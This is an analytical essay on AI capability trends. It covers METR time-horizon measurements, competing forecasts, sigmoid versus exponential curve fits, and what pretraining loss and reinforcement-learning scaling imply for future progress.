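Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also expected less after GPT-5, but for different reasons. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically, which made progress roughly 50% faster than the historical rate. Yet Greenblatt cut the probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development from about 25% to 15% by the start of 2029, and from 50% to 45% by the start of 2033.

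The two judgements are compatible because Greenblatt had begun 2025 thinking it plausible that companies would scale up reinforcement learning, get much larger training runs to work, and reach an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and no very large jump had come. Ruling out the fastest path lowers the chance of early automation, even if progress is quicker than the historical average. Greenblatt also saw the year as evidence against the idea that models had nearly reached the top of an S-curve soon after GPT-4.

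Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years, partly because the faster growth in 2025 might have been a one-time gain from o3. On METR's revised tasks, that pace would have raised the time horizon from GPT-5's three and a half hours to about 24 hours by 20 November 2026. METR's update on that date put the best models at about a working week, or 40 hours, which implies a doubling time of at most 134 days. METR had changed its tasks again, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the horizon kept growing at about the 2025 rate instead of slowing as Greenblatt had expected.

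Greenblatt's forecast also implied a two-week horizon around the start of 2028. A 40-hour horizon is one doubling short of that, and at the pace METR reported in November, the horizon would reach two weeks in the spring of 2027. Greenblatt expected it to take substantially more than a year to get from completing month-long test tasks 80% of the time to replacing research engineers. That expectation remains untested.

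### 2026: a forecast that was too cautious

Ajeya Cotra made the opposite mistake in forecasting, on 14 January 2026, that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at about five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised this slightly because growth might have sped up.

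Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the same month other researchers fitted a flattening S-curve to METR's data. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, half of Cotra's expected figure, only three weeks after the January forecast. On 5 March Cotra called that forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. By then, agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Those projects would take people weeks or months, though their specifications were unusually precise.

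The November result, a working week, fell between the two forecasts. It was well above the January median and close to that forecast's 80th percentile, but far short of 100 hours with six weeks of the year left. The shortfall may be due to the estimate for Opus 4.6, which fell from 12 hours to about seven when METR left out its public tasks. Doubling every 3.6 months from 12 hours in early February would give about 74 hours by 20 November, while starting from seven hours would give about 44, much closer to what METR found. The new tasks are also more open-ended than the software tasks Cotra was forecasting, which probably lowered the result.

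Cotra suspected that the time horizon would stop being a useful measure at around this length. A team can divide a month of software work into parts, which it can't usefully do with the job of finding one fault in a program. If agents can reliably complete 80-hour pieces, some of them might manage others and keep making progress on a project of any size. The measured horizon would then rise sharply with little new ability. Cotra thought this would probably not work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

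### What the trends show

In March 2025, METR first estimated that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post on METR's January 2026 revision, METR had already noted that growth might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but it had only six data points. The revision confirmed a faster doubling time of a little over four months. The post also predicted that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on compute.

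Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented METR's next results on 20 November, using the longer tasks it had added since. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that METR found recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. In the same update, models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. The predicted slowdown had not arrived by then, though it could still come in 2027.

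The doubling times of seven, four and 3.6 months cover different periods, so they don't show a steady acceleration. The January revision hardly changed the average since 2019, and the faster growth is in models released since about 2024. The fall from seven months to 3.6 is too large to come from METR's methods. It is a drop of almost half, whereas replacing the tasks in January shortened the doubling time by about a fifth, and the variations that ErnestScribbler tried changed it by less than a tenth.

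*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) disputes that the growth on METR's chart appears in ordinary research work. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of task that models can handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest.

The best ECI score also began rising faster when reasoning models arrived. Since September 2024 it has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI fits a separate straight line to each group. In September 2024 the line for reasoning models starts nearly five points above the other, which equals about nine months of progress at the old pace. If the old line had continued, the best score in June 2026 would have been about 144. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached that score in March 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5.

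To check whether the break was real, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, to the early data for each of its four measures and tested how well they predicted the next six months. Two separate lines did best for the three measures that had sped up. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for any particular shape. The fourth measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. Reasoning models arrived together with heavier reinforcement learning and more compute per answer, and the test cannot separate their effects.

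Since that break the ECI has risen along a nearly straight line, by about 13 points in each of the two years to September 2026. METR's investigators, however, concluded that progress at Anthropic between October 2025 and October 2026 had been about twice as fast as in the year before (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). They used Anthropic's internal version of the index, and the published report leaves out most of the evidence they found most informative.

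The public scores are consistent with part of that finding. The score of Anthropic's best released model rose by about 13.5 points a year between October 2024 and September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The highest score from any company did not rise faster, because OpenAI and Google held the record when Anthropic's run began and some of Anthropic's gain was catching up. These rates depend on which models are chosen as the first and last, so they are weak evidence for a doubling.

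The summer of 2026 could have prompted another plateau claim. No model beat Claude Fable 5 on the index between 9 June and 1 September, and by late August the trend line was about two and a half points above the record. But the record was still within the 90% range that Epoch AI expected for the next leading model, and an earlier gap, between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had been longer, at 104 days. Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had moved to the top by November.

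### One test, two generations

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model must break into and take over (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, never succeeded, but its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in every completed run without human help. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start, so the result is weak evidence of how a defended company would fare.

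A change from no successes to all successes also doesn't mean that skill jumped by the same amount. If an attack needs 20 steps in a row, raising a model's success rate per step from 80% to 99% would take it from about one success in 90 attempts to about four in five, because every step must succeed. Several generations of improving models can all score zero on a test like this, and an observer who looked only at those scores would report a plateau until a generation passed.

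## Telling a slowing curve from an exponential one

Forecasters would have trouble seeing a plateau coming in METR's chart of time horizons, even if a curve that will level off in 2027 is already bending. An S-curve stays close to an exponential until shortly before it is halfway to its ceiling, and time horizon estimates are too uncertain to show the difference for some months after that.

### Two curves with the same early growth

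If a quantity A grows exponentially at a proportional rate k, its growth at any moment is kA. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a study of AI systems that improve themselves, obtains the sigmoid by subtracting a second term:

growth = kA − kA² / K

K is the ceiling. While A is a small fraction of K, the second term is negligible and growth is practically exponential. As A approaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops. Solving the two equations gives

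exponential = K × e^x

sigmoid = K × e^x / (1 + e^x)

Here x is the time since the sigmoid's inflection point, in units of 1/k, the time in which the exponential grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The exponential divided by the sigmoid is 1 + e^x. Long before the inflection, e^x is close to zero, so the ratio is close to 1 and the curves nearly coincide.

If the exponential doubles every four months, one unit is 4 / 0.693, or about 5.8 months.

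| x | Time from the inflection | Sigmoid as a share of its ceiling | Exponential divided by sigmoid | Sigmoid's current doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 11.5 months before | 12% | 1.1 | 4.5 months |
| −1 | 5.8 months before | 27% | 1.4 | 5.5 months |
| 0 | at the inflection | 50% | 2.0 | 8 months |
| 1 | 5.8 months after | 73% | 3.7 | 15 months |
| 2 | 11.5 months after | 88% | 8.4 | 34 months |

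The sigmoid's doubling time increases by the same factor, 1 + e^x, because its proportional growth rate is k(1 − A/K) = k / (1 + e^x). The sigmoid adds the most hours per month at its inflection, so it looks steepest on an ordinary chart when its doubling time has already gone from four months to eight. On a logarithmic chart, where an exponential is a straight line, the sigmoid bends downwards from the start, at first too slightly to notice.

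### What measurement error hides

In its March 2026 note, METR estimated that a time horizon is often uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. The two curves differ by exactly a factor of two at the inflection, so one measurement taken then could barely separate them.

Some measurements are too imprecise to tell the two curves apart. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the true curve were a sigmoid and this model had come out 5.8 months after the inflection, the old exponential would put the frontier 3.7 times higher, at about 18 hours, which is still inside the interval. The larger task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January narrowed the intervals for recent models, but newer models soon reached its limits. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported METR's estimate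 for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

The forecaster also has to estimate the exponential's growth rate, and that estimate changes. METR's January revision cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Over two years, the shorter doubling time gives about 48-fold growth and the longer one about 21-fold. These differ by a factor of 2.2, slightly more than the gap between the slowing curve and the exponential at the inflection point.

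The trend is estimated more precisely than any single point on it. METR calculates each model's interval separately, but the models attempt the same tasks, so an unusual choice of tasks tends to shift several models' horizons in the same direction and affects the slope less. ErnestScribbler's variations, which could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, hardly changed the doubling time. If the doubling time had been four months, a lasting bend would therefore probably show up between six months and a year after the inflection, when the sigmoid would have covered 73% to 88% of the distance to its ceiling. With a seven-month doubling time, the wait would be about 10 to 20 months.

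Estimating the ceiling in advance is even harder. Suppose the exponential trend puts the time horizon of today's best model at five hours. If the true curve is a sigmoid, the model's horizon is 4 hours 33 minutes with a ceiling of 50 hours and 4 hours 57 minutes with a ceiling of 500 hours. The forecaster would have to detect a 24-minute difference in a quantity with an uncertainty of several hours to tell whether models will end up handling a week's work or three months' work.

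METR does not fit a logistic curve, or sigmoid, partly because small changes in the data produce wildly different ceilings when the data cover only the left side of the curve. METR also calls the logistic a poor fit because it has seen no sign of slowing. This second reason is less convincing, because a sigmoid with a high enough ceiling is indistinguishable from an exponential over the observed data and so can always fit about as well. The main objection is that such a fit would not show where the ceiling is.

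### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the curve had already passed its inflection point. They fitted a sigmoid, by release date, to the horizons of the 15 models that had led METR's chart, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR's original paper, which stopped at models from March 2025, had reported that such a fit put the inflection point far in the future. With the later models included, Ge and colleagues dated it to 6 June 2025.

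They also built a second curve to explain why growth might have looked exponential anyway. It treats a model's time horizon as the product of two abilities:

horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

The base term covers all gains from a model's size, its pretraining data and any later training that does not teach reasoning. The reasoning term applies only to models trained to write out a chain of thought. Each term is a sigmoid function of release date, and the constants γ1 and γ2 set how much each contributes. The fit put the base curve's inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the reasoning curve's on 6 June 2026.

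On this account, bigger pretraining runs drove progress until they became too expensive, and reasoning took over before progress flattened. The two-part curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. After that, the exponential keeps climbing, while the two-part curve levels off unless there is another advance as large as reasoning.

### Why a stack of sigmoids can look exponential

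Ge and colleagues support this account with a theorem. They prove that the product of k equally steep sigmoids, with inflection points evenly spaced in time, grows exponentially at first, then at a gradually falling rate, and flattens once the last sigmoid has passed its inflection point.

A product of several sigmoids can keep growing after some of them have flattened, because its proportional growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. A sigmoid well before its inflection point contributes its full rate, and one well past it contributes almost nothing. If four sigmoids start at the same rate and flatten one after another, the product first grows at four times the rate of a single sigmoid, then at three times, and so on until the last one flattens. Someone who saw only the product would have no direct evidence of how many factors were still improving.

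The theorem fits METR's record less well than it first appears to. With four factors, the doubling time would be a third longer after the first one flattened, twice its original length after the second, and four times after the third. A careful observer would notice this slowing on a logarithmic chart well before growth stopped. METR's doubling time instead shortened from about seven months to about four after reasoning models arrived.

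The formula that Ge and colleagues fitted avoids this difficulty. In the theorem, every factor contributes growth from the start, but in their formula reasoning adds nothing until developers train models to use it, so its arrival can speed growth up. The speed-up is therefore compatible with their account, but the theorem does not predict it. They also assume that base and reasoning abilities multiply, for the plausible reason that reasoning depends on a strong base model and makes it more useful. They acknowledge that this assumption still needs testing.

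### How well the fits held up

Ge and colleagues judged each curve by its errors on the same 15 models they had used to fit it. The single sigmoid had an average squared error of 27, a typical miss of about 5 minutes, while METR's exponential had an error of 340, a typical miss of about 18 minutes. The two-part curve had an error of 204 despite its extra parameters. These errors don't measure how well a curve predicts the next model. A sigmoid has one more adjustable parameter than an exponential and can match one almost perfectly, so it will nearly always have the smaller error when both are fitted to the same points in the same way. Epoch AI tested its candidate curves on data it had held back from fitting.

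The two curves were also fitted differently, as Ge and colleagues point out. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% error counts the same for every model. The single sigmoid was fitted by minimising errors in minutes. A 20% error on GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes is 27 minutes and adds about 750 to the sum of squares, while a 20% error on GPT-4's horizon of a few minutes adds about 1. The models of 2025 therefore almost entirely determine the sigmoid's shape, and the evidence that it bent comes from the three released after 6 June: Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

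Whether to fit the curve in minutes or in logarithms depends on the measurement errors. Least squares in minutes assumes that an error of half an hour is as likely for GPT-4 as for GPT-5, which cannot be true because GPT-4's whole horizon is only a few minutes. METR's intervals are multiplicative, often a factor of two each way, which favours logarithms. But a forecaster who cares about how many hours of work the next model can do has good reason to want the curve to fit the newest models closely.

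A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so its ceiling can be estimated from the horizon at its inflection date. METR's original horizons on either side of that date, 6 June, were 92 minutes for o3 and 110 minutes for Grok 4. The curve therefore passed through about 100 minutes, and its ceiling was about 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes. On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper appeared, METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart at 4 hours 49 minutes, which was already above that ceiling. That model was not among the 15 in the fit. Unless Ge and colleagues had raised the ceiling, including it would have increased the average squared error from 27 to more than 500.

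Opus 4.5 alone could not have refuted the sigmoid, because its interval began below the sigmoid's ceiling. The next result was much harder to reconcile with the curve. On 20 February, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. The model's horizon was about 12 hours, after METR corrected a calculation error in March. METR had already switched to its revised tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about 5.2 hours, slightly below the bottom of the Opus 4.6 interval, at 5.3 hours. The bottom of the interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 hours, is well above the adjusted ceiling.

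The two-part curve is harder to test because it diverged from METR's exponential only in July 2026. A seven-month doubling time starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes would put the horizon at six or seven hours that month. The reasoning curve was halfway to its ceiling in June, so it could at most double the horizon after that, and the base curve, 18 months past its inflection, should have had little left to add. The implied ceiling is around 13 hours, or 20 on the revised tasks. METR's November estimate of about a working week is twice the 20-hour ceiling, although METR had changed its tasks again. The measured horizons also exceeded the seven-month exponential, so the result counts against both forecasts and favours the faster trend since 2024.

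The evidence also goes against another part of the account. OpenAI's pretraining loss, the most direct public measure of base models, began falling about seven times faster in early 2026. If the curve for base models had passed its inflection point in November 2024, it should have kept flattening instead.

Ge and colleagues presented their curves to show how fragile existing extrapolations were, not as a forecast. They wrote that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they could not rule out either view from data alone. A later version for the ICML machine-learning conference, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, repeats these points under a bolder title and calls for better ways of testing forecasts. Their warning has held up better than their curves. METR's exponential explained 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons, but that could not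 show whether the trend would continue. A sigmoid that fitted the same models to within a few minutes was wrong within weeks because, as Ge and colleagues had warned, 15 data points can support very different forecasts.

### Whether past breakthroughs justify expecting more

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post directed partly at Ge and colleagues, makes a case against reading a bend into the chart that does not depend on the errors in one paper. It accepts that every exponential ends eventually but argues that it is unlikely to end just when somebody analyses it. It cites United Nations projections that repeatedly predicted falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasts that each year predicted solar installations would stop accelerating. The blogger picked these cases because the predicted bend failed to arrive, so they show that the mistake is common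 but not how common.

The same post contains a good example for the other side. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets, each of which improved until it reached its limit. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for what came after ramjets. A straight line through the record would have correctly averaged over the arrival of new engines for decades, then failed with little warning.

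People who trust the long trend can reply that AI's record has the same structure and is still in its rising phase. From 2019 to 2025, progress came from the growth of pretraining, the first training of models to follow instructions, and reasoning. Each gave way to another source of improvement, and the horizon doubled about every seven months on average. A forecaster who extends that line doesn't have to name the next advances, only assume that they will arrive about as often as before. Ge and colleagues accept this as a reasonable reading of METR's line because breakthroughs have been frequent, but they see no guarantee that the breakthroughs will continue.

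That assumption is weaker than it looks because there have been so few advances. If three large ones arrived at random over seven years, then at that rate the chance that none arrives in the next two years is about 42%. Progress could continue through such a gap if earlier advances still had room to improve, but it would stop if they were all close to their limits.

Astral Codex Ten recommends that someone who knows nothing about what drives the trend use Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the version it uses, a trend that has lasted T years has a t / (T + t) chance of ending within the next t years. Counted from 2019, the trend has lasted seven years, so by this formula it has a 2 in 9 chance, or 22%, of ending within two years.

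That answer depends heavily on the starting date. The rule uses the time since the trend last changed, and the frontier began improving faster when reasoning models arrived in September 2024. By December 2026 the faster trend was about two and a quarter years old, so the rule gives a nearly 50% chance of a change within two years. The chance of a slowdown is lower, because the change could be another acceleration.

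A forecaster who expects a plateau soon has to believe that the known sources of improvement are near their limits and that nothing comparable will replace them in time, while one who extends the trend has to believe that replacements will keep coming and that companies will keep paying for them. Evidence for either belief has to come from outside the curve. An epidemiologist can predict when an outbreak will slow, while cases are still doubling, by estimating how many people remain uninfected, and an engineer could have estimated a ramjet's top speed. For language models, the comparable facts are how much pretraining and reinforcement learning can still improve models, and how much more compute developers can afford.

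## Gains from pretraining and from reinforcement learning, and how each can run out

Pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL) have rarely improved at the same speed. Between early 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved, and almost all of the company's progress came from RL and longer reasoning. In 2026 pretraining began improving quickly again. Pretraining needs ever more compute and good text to keep improving, so progress slows when either runs short. RL brought large gains at low cost at first because developers had spent so little on it, and that advantage shrinks as RL takes a larger share of the budget.

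### What ten times more compute buys

OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss from much smaller models because loss falls along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues described it in 2020, and CoRecursive, a programming podcast, reproduces their charts. Loss falls as a power law in compute, in the amount of text and in the size of the model. For compute, the law is

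loss = A × C^(−α)

where C is the training compute, A is a constant and α sets how steeply loss falls. If α is 0.05, roughly the value in the 2020 study, ten times more compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. A developer whose model has a loss of 0.90 would reach 0.80 with ten times the compute, 0.71 with a hundred times and 0.64 with a thousand times. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

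These seemingly small drops in loss compound over a passage of text. Loss is an average per token, the short piece of text that a model predicts at each step. A loss of 0.90 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.80 means about 45%. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the better model gives the true text about 22,000 times the probability that the weaker one does.

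A developer who finds cleaner text or a better training recipe can reach the same loss with less compute, which has the same effect as buying more compute. Researchers call the combination of compute and better methods "effective compute".

### Loss in OpenAI's models since 2022

In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models, partly to support a proposal for shared limits on training. All the losses were measured on the same set of code from OpenAI's own software, which the models had not seen in training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Mowshowitz points out that loss then hardly moved for almost three years. GPT-4o and o3 were both at about 0.90, though GPT-4.5, a larger model, reached about 0.876. Loss began falling again with GPT-5.3 in early 2026, and later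 models went below 0.8. According to Pachocki, a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Cotra and Denain fitted a slow and a fast trend line to these losses, with yearly falls of 0.022 and 0.156. The lines meet in February 2026. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model, which has an even lower loss, so the fast line does not depend on that model.

The difference between those two rates matters a great deal for forecasts. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take a developer about five or six months at the new rate and roughly three years or more at the old one. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A forecaster who extends the loss curve may therefore still not know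 what kinds of work the next model will do.

### Why loss began to fall faster

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI caught up on work it had failed to do earlier. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a series of LessWrong posts, calls it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply all that research together and use the compute it had acquired in the meantime for larger training runs. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, and five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had time to scale up at least once more. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this account, but considers it the default explanation and faults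 METR for leaving it out.

The scaling law allows a rough test of this account. The value of α for OpenAI's code test is not public, so the table uses three assumed values.

| α | Loss after ten times more compute, starting from 0.90 | Growth in effective compute that would lower loss from 0.91 to 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 37-fold |
| 0.03 | 0.84 | about 400-fold |
| 0.02 | 0.86 | about 8,000-fold |

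The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the growth of effective compute at 10- to 30-fold a year, which comes to at least 3,000-fold over the roughly three and a half years between GPT-4 and the models of autumn 2026. In the first two rows, OpenAI needed much less growth than that, and in the third it needed an amount within the normal range. Ordinary growth in inputs would therefore have been enough to bring loss down this far if OpenAI had first fallen behind and then caught up, but the calculation does not prove that this happened. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would come close to settling the question.

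If gw is right, the fast decline should slow when OpenAI has used up its backlog of research and spare compute. It would be more likely to last if AI systems were finding the improvements. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's investigators tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current speed-up at Anthropic, but that estimate concerns overall capability at a different company. Pachocki writes that an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. That would be after the 2026 drop, so the drop probably came mostly from more ordinary work, though AI could have sped that work up.

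A third possibility, raised by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, is that the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured loss. The test set is small, but each model had to predict the same code, so an unusually easy or hard sample would shift all the losses in the same direction and leave the trend much the same. A more serious problem is that recent models train on more code, which could improve their predictions of OpenAI's software more than their predictions of other text. Ivanov checked for this in 19 open-weight models by comparing their losses on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses agreed closely. OpenAI's own models could still differ, and nobody outside the company can run the same check on them.

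OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for the change. Suppose two models find a passage equally probable, but one tokenizer cuts it into 100 tokens and the other into 125. A loss of 0.90 per token for the first model would then equal 0.72 per token for the second. The newer OpenAI tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which tends to produce fewer, longer tokens and therefore a higher loss per token. An uncorrected change would have hidden some progress in 2024, but it would not have produced a drop two years later unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

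### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December 2026. It starts with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three internal models from August, September and November 2026. Its height isn't comparable with that of OpenAI's curve, because each company tests on its own data. Anthropic's tokenizer also produces many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token (Davidmanheim 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) reports Kaplan's view that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

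Anthropic's November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher overall capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A second company, using different test data, has thus seen loss fall sharply, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's curve is an accident of measurement. It also weakens the catch-up explanation, because OpenAI's delays would not have affected Anthropic. But the evidence from Anthropic is thin, since a single model accounts for the steepest part of the drop.

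Anthropic does not appear to have relied on enormous training runs either. In the same article, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and often far fewer. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from better methods and data.

### Better data, better recipes and the limits of pretraining

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the gains from better training text from the gains from better model recipes, meaning a model's design and training settings. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly available recipe and a public collection of training text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit, to carefully filtered scrapes of the whole web. They then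 trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text. They scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses could not be compared fairly when the training text varied.

With the compute budget fixed at 10^19 operations, six years of better data improved models as much as 12.0 times more compute would have, and six years of better recipes as much as 3.7 times more. The two gains were mostly independent, with better data helping old recipes about as much as new ones. Multiplying them gives a 44-fold improvement, or about 1.9-fold a year, just under the low end of the two- to sixfold yearly gain from better methods reported in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

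The result may not carry over to frontier models, which use millions of times more compute. Small models benefit a great deal from careful filtering because they can store little of their training text, while mediocre text does large models little harm. Developers also train frontier models on up to 100 times more text than would make the most efficient use of training compute, because the resulting models are smaller and cheaper to run. If they filtered strictly, they would have to repeat the remaining text dozens of times, which gives worse results than training on a larger collection of lower quality. Patel and Han also think their method undervalues better training recipes. Many of the most important ones let developers use far more compute without training becoming unstable or running out of memory, and a study of small models cannot detect that benefit.

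If data has been the main source of pretraining gains, those gains could run out even if developers add more chips. The internet is growing much more slowly than compute, and filtering a fixed collection of text can help only so much. Developers already train on synthetic data, which is text written by models. Patel and Han did not test whether it can replace new human text, but they have no particular reason to think it can't. Loss began falling again in 2026, which is mild evidence that the supply of useful text has not yet stopped progress, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that much of the work of improving data is easy to automate, because an AI system can train small models on different text and keep whatever works best.

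Pretraining also faces a limit unrelated to supplies, because text is partly unpredictable and loss therefore has a floor that no method can go below. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown floor among the difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged. There might be little warning before the floor slows progress. Suppose that loss is now 0.76 and that a 1% increase in compute lowers it by 0.05%. Reaching 0.70 would take about five times as much compute without a floor and about six times as much with a floor at 0.50, so the two cases would be hard to tell apart. Reaching 0.60 would take about 110 times as much compute without the floor and about 690 times as much with it.

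### Higher scores at the same loss

Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities emerge mainly from better prediction of text. Kaplan replied that loss cannot measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. The best evidence for this comes from OpenAI's older models, as shown by figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), which use scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

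| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, yet it scored 12 points below o3. Epoch AI's public index shows the same pattern, with a smaller gap of about 18 points between GPT-4o and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

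RL can have this effect because a base model often has the knowledge a task requires but doesn't use it reliably. Suppose a base model solves a programming problem in one attempt out of 50. RL makes whatever led to the successful attempt more likely. Over many problems, the model develops habits that help it succeed, such as checking intermediate results and abandoning an approach that has failed. The model can improve in this way without getting better at predicting the next token of code written by others.

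Because o1 and o3 were reasoning models, part of the gain came from using more compute on each question. A model that has not learned to reason usually gains little from that extra compute, and much of what RL teaches is how to use it well.

### Why the early gains from RL were cheap

The extra compute needed to scale up RL by a given factor depends on how much compute RL already uses. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and at first only one for RL.

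| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase in RL compute adds 9% to the developer's total, so the developer can raise RL a hundredfold within a year without waiting for new data centres. Once RL makes up most of the total, it can grow only about as fast as total training compute. At the fivefold yearly growth of recent years, a tenfold increase in RL takes about 17 months. Progress from RL would then slow markedly, even if each tenfold increase still brought as large a gain as the one before.

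Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that the gains from each tenfold increase in RL compute are also poor. Using OpenAI's benchmark results for its reasoning models, Ord estimates that a developer typically has to use 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from giving the model 100 times more compute per answer. By that ratio, ten times more RL compute helps only about as much as three times more compute per answer. Ord concludes that developers could scale up RL so much only because they started from a very low base, and that such large increases will soon be impractical. Most further gains of this kind would have to come from longer reasoning.

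Relying on more reasoning to improve models would change the economics of automation, because a developer pays for training once but someone pays for reasoning on every task. If a model needed 100 times as much reasoning to do a job acceptably, a task that had cost 10 cents in compute would cost $10. Employers might then find a person cheaper for some work even if a model could do it.

In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI agrees that when a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer, extra reasoning often seems more efficient than more RL. But it argues that RL can also teach a model to do tasks that no amount of extra thinking would have made possible. It adds that high reasoning costs may not last, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls rapidly. It also calls the data on RL scaling thin and says developers have probably made RL more efficient since o1 and o3.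 These are good reasons to doubt that Ord's ratio of 10,000 to 100 still holds for the newest models, but they do not affect the arithmetic in the table, which depends only on RL's share of total compute.

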